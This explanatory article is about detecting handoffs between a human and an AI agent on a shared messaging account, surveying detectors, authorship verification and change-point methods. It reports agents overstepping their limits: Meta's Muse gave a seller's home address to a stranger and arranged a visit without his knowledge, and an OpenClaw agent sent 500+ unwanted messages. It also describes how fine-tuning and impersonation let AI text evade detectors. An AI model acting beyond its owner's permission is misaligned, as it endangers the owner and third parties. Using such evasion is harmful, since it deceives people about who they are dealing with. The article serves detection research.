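# Detecting when control of a conversation switches between a human and an AI

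## What a handoff is and what an outside observer can see

A handoff is the point in a conversation when control of an account passes from a person to an AI system or back. The account keeps its name, so everyone else sees a single participant. Detecting a handoff means establishing, from the evidence an observer has, that control changed and between which two messages.

The AI system is usually an agent, which is software that runs on a language model and can act on someone's behalf, for example by sending a message. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. When the two use the same account or login, they have a shared identity, and setting one up now takes minutes. In WPP's *OpenClaw for messaging*, a hands-on test of the open-source agent OpenClaw, the tester linked the agent to a personal WhatsApp number by scanning a QR code. The agent could then read the whole inbox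 and write to anyone, and it looked the same as the owner to recipients. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT can now control Messages on the Mac for some reason* (2026) describes a similar feature in a mainstream product, which can read a user's entire message history and write texts.

Outside observers can disagree about when a handoff happened, as a case from September 2026 shows. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new agent, handle the sale. Sataua (2026) reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer thought he was talking to Robb the whole time, according to the Guardian's report as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's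 Home Address* (2026). An hour after he gave up and left, he received an apology from Robb's account. The Guardian's report puts Robb's own first message 24 hours later, which would mean Muse wrote the apology. A Chinese report based on Robb's screenshots, 华尔街见闻's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, treats the same apology, sent at 10:27 pm, as Robb's own first reply, which puts the handoff most of a day earlier.

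### An example thread

In an invented example, Nadia is selling a used bicycle, and her account sends ten messages to a buyer, Tom. She writes the first six herself. When a meeting starts, she switches on her AI agent, which writes and sends the last four. The table leaves out Tom's replies.

| Message | Sent | Words | Content | Written and sent by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:04 | 6 | The bicycle is still available | Nadia |
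| 2 | 12:09 | 14 | Frame size and age | Nadia |
| 3 | 12:10 | 4 | Corrects the age | Nadia |
| 4 | 12:31 | 19 | Describes a scratch on the frame | Nadia |
| 5 | 12:48 | 9 | Turns down Tom's first offer | Nadia |
| 6 | 12:52 | 11 | Names her lowest price | Nadia |
| 7 | 13:20 | 24 | Accepts Tom's new offer | Agent |
| 8 | 13:21 | 31 | Proposes two collection times | Agent |
| 9 | 13:24 | 22 | Gives the address | Agent |
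| 10 | 13:26 | 17 | Confirms the time | Agent |

Tom can see or count everything here except the last column. The handoff happens between messages 6 and 7, and the average message grows from 10.5 words before it to 23.5 after. But the conversation also moves from haggling to practical arrangements at that point, and Nadia might well have written longer messages for those herself.

### Composing, sending and answering

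Three questions about any one of these messages are easy to run together: who composed the words, who decided to send them, and who answers for them. The sociologist Erving Goffman separated similar roles inside the everyday idea of a "speaker". In his definitions, which Kišiček and Žagar's collection *What do we know about the world?* (2013) reproduces, the animator produces the utterance, the author selects the sentiments and the words, and the principal is "someone who is committed to what the words say". A person reading a deposition aloud animates words that someone else wrote and stands behind. O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, carry the scheme over to academic writing. They allow several parties to share a role, and they conclude that an AI can do much of the author's work while a human principal stays accountable. (Goffman's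 "principal" is whoever the words commit. An agent's principal is whoever the agent acts for, and that person may disown what it wrote.)

Goffman's scheme doesn't treat the decision to send a message separately, probably because a person who speaks has usually decided to. Software, however, can send a message that nobody chose to send at that moment. Control, which changes at a handoff, is the decision about what the account says and whether a message goes out.

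The answers can differ in ordinary situations. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot to describe the scratch and pastes the result in as message 4. The chatbot wrote the words, but she chose to send them and Tom will hold her to them, so no handoff has taken place. If she instead dictates message 9 word for word and tells her agent to send it once Tom has agreed a price, the words are hers but the agent decides when to send them.

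Approval by a single click is harder to classify. If the agent drafts message 8 and Nadia taps "approve" without reading it, she has formally kept control. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives were concerned that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed on permission the user gave earlier. In Robb's sale, a standing message setting let Muse reply to buyers, but Robb expected another request for approval before any visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). When Sood (2026) wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, it was still unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.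 Robb still answered for the messages, and he and the buyer eventually made amends. In other cases, no person decides on the messages at all. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, after which it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and spam to other contacts.

These cases show a limit of analyzing wording. A perfect detector of AI prose would correctly flag the pasted message 4 and correctly pass the dictated message 9, but neither result would locate the handoff.

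### What counts as AI-generated text

A human and an AI can compose a text together in varying degrees. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) sorts texts into four classes: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement, and fully AI-generated, where the model receives only a topic or direction. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025) uses a percentage instead, because a user's own words in the prompt can reappear in the output. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale is enough. A passage may be AI-generated and fully reviewed, or it may take its ideas from an AI without containing any AI-written sentences. The proposal therefore records form, generation and evaluation separately, with intent, control and traceability as optional additions.

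Researchers who build detectors have not agreed on what counts as machine-generated text either. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) compare three published definitions. The broadest covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". The second covers the output of any system that uses a neural language model. The narrowest covers only cohesive, grammatical and pertinent content that a large language model generates. If Nadia types message 2 and an AI tool corrects her grammar, the message is machine text under the broadest definition and arguably human text under the narrowest. A garbled reply from a malfunctioning agent would meet the second definition but not the narrowest, which requires good grammar.

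To test how this affects a detector, Geng and Poibeau had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* under four slightly different instructions, then ran the results through a detector called Fast-DetectGPT. With one choice of scoring model, the detector estimated a 33% chance that Turing's own paragraph was machine-generated. Half of the twenty machine-edited versions scored lower than that, and the full set ranged from 19% to 79%. GPT-3.5's version scored 27% when the instruction began "Polish" and 79% when it began "Please polish". Chance may explain some of the spread, because each model produced only one output per instruction.

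Geng and Poibeau suspect that the long disagreement over whether AI text is detectable has less to do with technique than with how much human editing each side assumes, and in what setting. That seems right, though these assumptions matter more for some handoffs than others. When an agent works alone towards a goal, as Nadia's does from message 7 on, its text falls near the fully generated end of every scale, so how we define AI text starts to matter only when she edits its drafts.

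### Who wants to know, and what they can see

Tom's main concern is trust. *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (2023) surveyed representative samples of 477 people in the UK and 765 in the US, who rated secret use of AI in personal messages as less acceptable than open use and overestimated how much other people use it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. But most interviewees in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort, and one was close to tears on learning that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her. All the interviewees used AI for such advice themselves, which may have made them lenient.

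Tom has only the text and the message times to go on, and reading alone is an unreliable way to tell whether a human or an AI wrote something. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) summarises earlier research in which most people could not reliably tell AI text from human text and relied on false cues such as wordiness or grammatical errors. In the group discussions studied in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of participants in groups with no AI believed that one was present. The AI participants' style also varied with their instructions, as those given a persona used first-person language in 94% of their contributions, compared with 7% for the generic ones.

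A platform can see much more. Its session data can show which device or program sent each message, and sometimes it records control directly. On Facebook business Pages, several applications, some automated and some staffed, can answer under one name, and Meta's *Conversation Routing* calls the one responsible for replying the "thread owner". According to Meta's *messaging_handovers Webhook Event Reference*, when Meta's own business agent passes a conversation on, the business's software receives a notice that can include a reason, such as a customer asking for a human. This notice goes to the business and identifies an application, but it doesn't establish who or what is writing the messages sent through that application.

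The model provider holds a different part of the evidence. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the service where an agent acts sees actions, accounts and network traffic, while the model provider keeps logs tied to a customer's account, and neither can easily match its records to the other's. In Robb's case, Meta ran both the marketplace and the agent, so it was unusually well placed to match them. A model provider may also hold the key to a watermark, a statistical pattern that it adds to generated text and can later test for.

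Employers want to know whether an employee or an AI agent made a commitment in the firm's name. If the agent used the employee's login, an ordinary access log shows the same name for both. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore advises against running agents under their principal's credentials, and *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, requires logs to distinguish the agent from the user because "an agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user". *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that a court cannot begin to assess human negligence until someone has identified the AI that acted and tied its actions to a person.

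| Observer | Text and times | Session data | Watermark key | Agent's logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other party (Tom) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Platform | Yes, unless encrypted | Yes | Only if it also supplies the model | Only if it also runs the agent |
| Model provider | What passed through its model | Its own side only | If it watermarks | Usually |
| Employer | On work accounts | On work systems | No | For agents it manages |
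| Court | What the parties produce | By order | Test results, by order | By order |

### Tokens and probabilities

Observers who have only the text depend on a property of the programs that write it. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a short word or a fragment of a longer one. After "Yes, the bike is still", a model might give "available" a probability of 0.90 and "unsold" 0.001 (the figures are invented). To write, the system picks a token, usually by a weighted draw that favours the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole message is the product of the steps:

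P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle easily, so researchers usually take logarithms. The quantity −log₂ P measures how surprising a token is. It is about 0.15 bits for "available" and about 10 bits for "unsold".

An observer can run the same calculation on existing text, such as Nadia's message, to get the probability of each token she chose. *HACo-Det* (2025) describes how GLTR, an early detection tool, used these probabilities. GLTR rests on the assumption that models draw too heavily on a limited part of natural language. It measures each token's probability, its rank in the model's list of candidates, and the entropy, which is low when one continuation dominates and high when many are plausible. The assumption is less reliable for chat messages, where a model and a person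 may write the same thing. Muse's opening line to Robb's buyer, "Yep still available!", could have come from any seller.

### Thresholds and errors

A detector turns such measurements into a detection score, which tends to be higher for AI text, and flags every message whose score passes a chosen threshold. It can flag a human message, which is a false positive, or fail to flag an AI message, which is a missed detection. The false positive rate is the share of human messages that it flags.

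Suppose people wrote 900 of 1,000 messages and an AI wrote the other 100. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector might flag 45 of the human messages, a false positive rate of 5%, and 80 of the AI messages, missing 20%. Of its 125 flags, 36% would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might reduce the false flags to 9 and the correct ones to 50. Only 15% of the flags would then be wrong, but the detector would miss half of the AI messages. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off. As Geng and Poibeau point out, 85% accuracy means 15% errors but doesn't show which kind they are.

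Finding a handoff is harder, because the detector has to classify every message in the thread correctly. With the lower threshold, and assuming independent errors, a detector has about a 30% chance (0.95⁶ × 0.80⁴) of clearing all six of Nadia's messages and flagging all four of her agent's. If Nadia had written all ten herself, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 40%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one person's messages share a style. Geng and Poibeau cite work finding that false positives fall disproportionately on non-native English speakers and on scholars with distinctive styles. Such a writer could draw several false flags in a row, which would look much like a handoff from outside.

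## Scoring a single message as human or AI

A text-based method has to give a message a numerical score before it can flag the message or locate a switch. The score can come from a language model's probabilities, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a comparison with the account owner's earlier messages. The first two give a generic score, which separates AI text from human text in general. The third shows whether the message resembles the writing of one person, such as Nadia.

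### Scores from token probabilities

The simplest score is the average log-probability of a message's tokens. Its weakness is that some messages are predictable whoever writes them, while others contain a street name that no model could guess. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, therefore compared each token with the alternatives available at the same point. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, write the resulting statistic as an average over the n tokens of a text:

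score = (1/n) × Σᵢ [log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) − Eᵢ]

Eᵢ is the expected log-probability at position i, which is the average over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The score is positive when the writer chose more probable tokens than sampling from the model would produce on average.

Suppose that after "You can collect it" the model gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.5 and "today" and "tonight" 0.25 each. In base 2 their log-probabilities are −1, −2 and −2, so the expected log-probability is −1.5. Choosing "tomorrow" adds 0.5 to the sum, and choosing "tonight" subtracts 0.5. A writer who keeps choosing the most likely word gets a high score.

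According to Bao and colleagues, AI text scores higher because a model learns the collective habits of many writers and so tends to choose probable tokens. A single person picks words to suit a meaning and a situation, and these are often less probable. The AI system's settings also affect the score. If it drew the three words above in exactly those proportions, the gains and losses would cancel and its average score would be zero. Chat systems usually favour likely tokens more strongly than that, for example by ruling out the unlikely ones, which raises the score. Human text averages close to zero because a well-trained model's probabilities are roughly right for it.

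Tom doesn't know which model Nadia's agent uses, so he would have to compute the score with a different one. Bao and colleagues tested this situation on news, fiction and biomedical answers, using small open models to score text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4. However, both models are now several generations old, and the tests used passages rather than chat messages.

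### How message length affects the score

A short message leaves the statistic little to average. For text that comes from the model itself, Li and colleagues approximate the variance of the score as

variance ≈ (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n²

where vᵢ is the variance of the log-probability at position i. If the positions vary about equally, the sum grows in proportion to n, and the whole expression falls roughly as 1/n. Message 8 in Nadia's thread has 31 words and message 3 has only four. The score of message 3 therefore has nearly eight times the variance and nearly three times the standard deviation.

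Bao and colleagues originally divided the total gap by its standard deviation instead of by n. This keeps the spread of scores at about one whatever the length, but if the gap per token stays the same, the average score for AI text grows with the square root of length. Their AI passages typically scored around 3 and their human passages around 0. AI passages a ninth as long would average about 1, and many of them would have scores typical of human passages.

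How long does a message need to be? Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for any score that averages over tokens:

n = (1/ρ) × [(a × s₀ + b × s₁) / (m₁ − m₀)]²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the average per-token scores of human and AI text, and s₀ and s₁ are their standard deviations. The constants a and b depend on the false positive rate the user will accept and the detection rate they want. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so ρ, a number between 0 and 1, scales the token count down to the equivalent number of independent tokens. In Janga and Zhan's simulation, the AI average was a quarter of a standard deviation above the human average, and catching 80% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate took 298 tokens. Nadia's agent writes only 94 words in total. Halving the gap between the averages would quadruple the required length, and changing the threshold couldn't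 compensate for the smaller gap.

Janga and Zhan also tested existing detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, using AI text from two small open models. One detector was Binoculars, which scores a text with two related models and compares the results. Another used the average log-probability. They set a separate threshold for each text length, so that the detectors would flag about 5% of human texts at every length.

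| Length in tokens | AI texts caught by Binoculars | AI texts caught by average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

For texts of 10 tokens, scoring by average log-probability works no better than flagging 5% of texts at random. Most of Nadia's messages are about that long.

The threshold also has to suit the text's length. Janga and Zhan set a Binoculars threshold on 200-token texts. When they applied it to 10-token texts, it flagged 29% of the human-written ones as AI. They suggest that a detector return "insufficient evidence at this length" whenever it can't reach a chosen detection rate. If that rate were 80%, none of their detectors would have given a verdict on texts of up to 200 tokens.

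*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports a similar decline for Fast-DetectGPT, which wasn't part of that comparison. At a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32% when the length dropped to 50 words. Binoculars held steady in that study, which conflicts with Janga and Zhan's results, perhaps because the two studies used different texts and AI models.

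Chat messages may be even harder to classify. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that AI-generated social media messages are harder to detect when the model could read the conversation before writing. Nadia's agent can read the conversation, since it has to know what Tom offered. *CrisisFake* (2026), a paper on posts about disasters, warns that the statistical cues that work on essays and news can be weak or even reversed in short posts.

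### Classifiers that learn from examples

To build a classifier, developers collect texts whose authorship they know, label them as human or AI, and adjust the classifier's weights until its output, usually a number between 0 and 1, separates the two groups. A classifier can pick up cues that a probability score doesn't measure directly, such as emojis, but what it learns may hold only for the writers and models in its training data.

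Training a language model further on human writing, which is called fine-tuning, can make its output much harder to detect. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained a classifier on tweets by GPT-4o, and it identified further tweets by the same model with 99.9% accuracy. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 real tweets, accuracy fell to 71.6%, even though they retrained the classifier on the new output. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector they used without adjustment, fell from 94.5% to 49.4%, no better than guessing. GPT-4o's original tweets were longer than human ones and full of emojis, and fine-tuning removed most of both differences. They fine-tuned four models, at a cost of between 3 cents and $26 each.

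In a chat, a classifier can also use the previous message. Zhou and Rui built a detector that does this in *Utterance-level Detection Framework for LLM-Involved Content Detection in Conversational Setting* (EACL 2026). Their human conversations came from three existing collections: chats about Wikipedia topics, chats between people playing assigned characters, and dialogues from English listening exams. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to generate more than 90,000 conversations between two AI speakers. They also recruited 20 people, who held about 2,000 conversations with these models.

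The detector processes a conversation in rounds, each made up of a message and its reply. In each round, a small neural network encodes both, combines them, provisionally classifies the replier as human or AI, and passes information to the next round. During training, Zhou and Rui randomly deleted some of the opening speaker's messages so that the classification would depend mainly on the replies.

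On GPT-4o dialogues, the detector was 98.14% accurate. Fast-DetectGPT was 52.31% accurate on single utterances and 76.00% on whole conversations. The table also gives results for other models and for SeqXGPT, an earlier trained detector.

| Detector | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, single utterances | 52.31% | 81.01% | 73.57% | 78.19% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, whole conversations | 76.00% | 97.86% | 98.27% | 96.32% |
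| SeqXGPT | 98.11% | 91.73% | 90.51% | 92.31% |
| Zhou and Rui's detector | 98.14% | 98.59% | 98.73% | 95.89% |

The new detector's lead over Fast-DetectGPT is usually smaller than in the GPT-4o column. Zhou and Rui ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo, a small and much older scoring model, and it still did slightly better than their own detector on whole Gemini conversations. Whole conversations were also easier to classify than they sound. The dataset sizes imply that about nine in ten of the AI conversations from the three main models had an AI on both sides, so nearly all the text was AI text. On single utterances, however, Fast-DetectGPT trails in every column. In Zhou and Rui's examples of its errors, it rated a human conversation about Iceland 76% likely to be AI and a GPT-4o conversation about colours only 14% likely.

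The detector's accuracy on a single message is lower than 98%. After one round it was right 85.65% of the time, or 88.30% when Zhou and Rui trained it only on single rounds, and accuracy rose as the chat went on. Some of that accuracy may come from quirks in the collections of human messages, one of which limited messages to 15 words. On longer answers in five fields that the training data didn't cover, accuracy ranged from 78% to 93%.

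Each test dialogue has the same responder throughout, so the tests don't cover a switch in the middle of a thread. The detector carries information forward from earlier messages. If an AI took over after six messages from Nadia, her earlier messages could lower the seventh message's score when it should rise.

*EMMM, Explain Me My Model!* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for customer service, where AI systems might pose as customers. EMMM uses both the words of a message and its dialogue acts, which are labels for what the message does, such as stating a preferred hotel area. It keeps up to three words and three acts per message that most affected the score, masks the rest, and classifies the customer from what remains of the conversation. It then gives the human operator a short explanation in plain English. The whole process took 2.2 seconds per message on hotel dialogues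 and 4.7 seconds on travel dialogues.

On the same two sets of dialogues, EMMM scored 0.977 and 0.995 on macro-F1, which accounts for both false flags and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. A simple neural network that used only word frequencies did slightly better, with 0.991 and 0.998, so vocabulary alone was almost enough to separate the human and AI customers. The AI customers tended to ask for recommendations, while the human customers were more likely to mention a wife or friends. That difference might not hold for an agent like Nadia's, which knows her plans and could mention her friends too. Here again, one party wrote all of the customer's messages.

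### Comparing a message with the owner's earlier writing

Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two sets of text. For a shared account, one set is the owner's earlier messages and the other is the message in question. The comparison uses stylometric features, which are measurable habits of writing. Function words such as "the", "but" and "to" are useful because people choose them with little thought and need them for any topic. Short character sequences capture spellings, contractions and word endings. Punctuation and message length also vary from person to person. If Nadia's older chats contain many four-word corrections like message 3, a run of long messages with no such corrections is a slight sign that someone or something else is writing.

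*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes several ways to check whether the owner wrote a text. N-gram tracing measures how many character sequences two texts share, and the paper uses sequences of nine characters. The impostors method checks whether a text is closer to the owner's writing than to texts by other people. LambdaG builds a small statistical model of the owner's grammar and compares its predictions with those of models for other writers. Neural systems such as LUAR, which was trained on Reddit posts, turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same author have similar lists.

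Since a change of topic can look like a change of author, Zeng and Nini masked the topic for the methods that don't use neural networks. Masking replaces content words with their part of speech, so "a scratch near the pedal" becomes "a [noun] near the [noun]". They then converted every method's score into a log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = log [P(score | the owner wrote the text) / P(score | someone else wrote it)]

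A positive value supports the owner as the author, a negative one supports someone else, and a value near zero settles nothing.

Forensic linguists have long used such comparisons when one person took over another's phone or email account. Zeng and Nini recount several murder cases in which the killer wrote to the victim's family or friends to hide the death. After the murders of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005, the killers sent texts from the victims' phones. Jamie Starbuck emailed his wife Debbie's relatives and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed her frequent semicolons and copied them, but linguists could tell that hers played a different grammatical role. All of these impostors were human, and the investigators had far more text than a single message.

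A personal baseline helps in two situations where a generic score fails. If Nadia's normal style looks like AI text, a generic detector may flag every message she sends, but her messages will still match her history. If her agent runs on a model that no detector was trained on, its writing may still differ from hers. But a mismatch doesn't show that an AI took over, because Nadia's brother might have borrowed her phone. A message that both scores as AI text and departs from the owner's habits is better evidence of a handoff than a message that does only one of these.

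A personal comparison needs a good deal of text. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) tested LUAR on blog posts averaging about 200 words. LUAR's AUC was 0.76 when comparing single posts and 0.96 when comparing sets of five. Zeng and Nini's tweet experiment used 2,000 tokens of known writing per author and 500 tokens of disputed writing, which is many tweets. Tom has 63 words from Nadia before the switch, far too few for a baseline. A platform or an employer might have years of her messages, but the disputed text would still be short unless they combined several messages.

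Even a long baseline is less useful when the owner's style varies. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, measured LUAR distances between product reviews and found that some pairs by one person were as far apart as pairs by different people. Reviews of this kind are about 700 words long and fairly uniform in purpose, whereas one person's messages can range from jokes with a friend to a complaint to a landlord, and an angry or hurried reply may look unlike anything else in the account. LUAR was designed to work across topics, but Zeng and Nini note that it still degrades when the subject and setting change a lot. In Nadia's thread, the topic changes at the handoff, so a poor match after message 6 could be due to the new topic or the handoff itself. The best baseline would be her earlier messages arranging a sale, if she has any.

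The baseline may also already contain AI text. If Nadia regularly pastes in wording from a chatbot, as she might have done for message 4, her history will partly resemble her agent's writing, and a later handoff will be harder to detect.

### How well an AI can imitate one person

An agent that can read its owner's inbox, like the one in WPP's test, has plenty of examples of the owner's style to copy. But in studies from 2025 and 2026, models prompted with examples or instructions mostly failed to imitate ordinary people well enough to pass authorship verification.

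Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a one-sentence request to having the model draft several plans and vote on them, but none was consistently better. Six authorship verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, the tweets most firmly. LUAR and a similar system even rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. One likely reason is that people repeat their favourite words and phrases, so the imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the writing they copied. These systems may therefore be detecting AI text as well as checking authorship.

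The same difference might not appear in a live chat. Dawkins and colleagues found that tweets from models without fine-tuning had a less varied vocabulary than human tweets. But the models' tweets were longer, and longer texts repeat more words, whereas Zeng and Nini compared texts of equal length. Zeng and Nini also removed emojis and shortened drawn-out spellings (such as "sooo") before comparing the texts. Both are strong personal habits in chat, so a real investigation would have them as extra evidence, but an agent can easily copy them.

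Sawant measured how much prompting changes a model's style. Qwen 3, an open model, imitated 50 bloggers' posts after receiving sample posts, a description of the blogger's style, or samples with measurements of sentence length and word use. On LUAR's similarity scale, two sets of posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756, and sets by different bloggers averaged 0.626. The imitations scored only 0.494 to 0.508 against their targets, so they were less similar to them than different bloggers were to each other. With no information about the blogger, the model scored 0.484. The model wrote differently for different bloggers, but its own style outweighed those differences.

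Gupta and Ishihara tested how well newer models could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about another type of product. An imitation counted as successful if its LUAR distance from the real reviews was below the threshold that best separated same-author from different-author pairs.

| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
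| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini succeeded largely by copying sentences from the reviews it had read. With the simpler of two prompts, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in those reviews. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches when they compared the reviewers' own reviews with one another. Telling Gemini not to copy only reduced its matches to 690. An investigator could search for reused sentences in a long review, but this would help less with chat, where people often repeat the same short phrases themselves.

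The reviewers in this experiment were the 100 with the most consistent style out of 2,144, and people with less consistent habits would be harder to verify. The models were those available in January 2026, and later ones may imitate better. The outcome also depends on how hard someone tries. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks, using open models, got past verification systems up to 78% of the time. The informality of chat may make casual attempts harder. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggle to imitate everyday authors, and according to Gupta and Ishihara's summary, the models did worse on forums and blogs than on news articles and emails.

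Fine-tuning an agent on its owner's messages is probably a more serious threat than any prompt. Sawant expects that closing the gap will require this kind of training. In the tweet experiment, fine-tuning on 2,000 examples was very effective against generic detectors. Those examples came from strangers, so the model learned only how people tweet in general. An agent trained on several years of Nadia's own messages could learn her function words, her punctuation and her four-word corrections. If it succeeded, the generic score and the personal baseline would both show little change at message 7, and Tom would need evidence other than the wording.

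## Locating the switch in a finished thread

An observer who has the whole thread can judge its messages together. If an account's scores stay low for several messages and then stay high, that pattern is evidence of a handoff even when no single message is conclusive. Statisticians call the position where a series changes its behaviour a change point and have standard methods for finding one. These methods work on any score that differs between Nadia and her agent, whether generic or personal, and on the traces of a watermark.

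### From style changes to human–AI boundaries

Early research on this problem looked for switches between human writers. Teams in PAN, a series of text forensics competitions, tried to find where the writer changes in a document by several people. Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023), in *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, then studied social media accounts that an AI takes over. They built 250 artificial timelines of 25 tweets, each switching once from human tweets to tweets from GPT-2 or a similar small model. Their method measures features of each tweet, such as its word count, punctuation and range of vocabulary, and looks for a change point in each feature separately. If at least 15% of the features have one, the method reports a switch at the position where the most features change.

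It found the exact position in 82.2% of the timelines and came within two tweets of it in 89.2%. Two systems from the PAN competitions, which treated each tweet as a paragraph, found the exact position in 76.1% and 67.2%. These results are encouraging for threads because messages, like tweets, are often short. But the models that wrote the AI tweets were far weaker than current ones, and every timeline in this test contained a switch. The human and AI tweets in a timeline also shared a topic, unlike Nadia's messages before and after the handoff.

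*AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT* (Kushnareva, Gaintseva et al., 2023) looks for the switch inside a single document. It uses ten-sentence texts from a website where people try to spot the sentence at which a model takes over. The best classifier found the exact boundary in 49.6% of texts and came within one sentence in 79.7%. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 15.3% of the time, and GPT-4, when simply asked for the boundary, was right 6.4% of the time. On a second set of texts, which ChatGPT had continued, a classifier that used only sentence lengths was right in 25.7% of cases, nearly twice the rate of the most common answer, so length could help in Nadia's thread too.

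*SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) was a competition with a similar task, in which teams had to find the word where a human text ends and a model's continuation begins. Only 11 of the 30 systems beat the organisers' baseline, which missed the true position by 21.5 words on average. The best system missed it by an average of 15.7 words, which is the average length of a message in Nadia's thread. The teams trained their systems on peer reviews with ChatGPT continuations, and the test also included student essays and continuations by other models.

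All these texts switch at most once, and only from human to AI. People who write with an AI assistant switch back and forth much more often. *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, studied 1,445 essays from CoAuthor, a collection by 63 writers who could ask a GPT-3 assistant for sentences and then accept, edit or reject them. It compared classifying each sentence separately with first dividing the essay into runs of sentences by the same author and then classifying each run. The table gives the results as kappa, averaged over ten classifiers. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect labels. SegFormer is a program that divides text into runs.

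| Average run in the essay | Average number of switches | Each sentence separately | Runs from SegFormer | True runs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 sentences | 13.7 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 3 to 6 sentences | 9.9 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Over 6 sentences | 4.2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Dividing the essay before classifying it helped only when each author's runs of sentences were long. A missed switch leaves two authors' sentences in one segment, so any single label is wrong for some of them. A false switch does less damage because it only gives the classifier shorter segments. In a thread, change-point methods therefore work better on an agent that takes over for an afternoon than on one that writes every second message.

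Even with the true runs, kappa stayed below 0.5. Zeng and colleagues think this is partly because the writers picked the suggestions they liked and sometimes edited them, which brought the AI's sentences closer to human writing. When an agent sends its own messages, no person selects or edits them first.

### Finding one switch

The usual tool for a single change is the CUSUM statistic (short for "cumulative sum"). It tries every possible split of the thread and compares the average score before the split with the average after it. For a split after message t in a thread of N messages:

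C(t) = √[t × (N − t) / N] × |average of scores 1 to t − average of scores t+1 to N|

The estimated switch is the split with the largest C(t). The square root gives less weight to splits that leave few messages on one side, because an average over few messages can be high or low by chance. In a thread of ten messages, the square root equals 1.58 for a split in the middle and 0.95 for a split after the first or ninth message, so a split near either end needs a bigger jump to be chosen.

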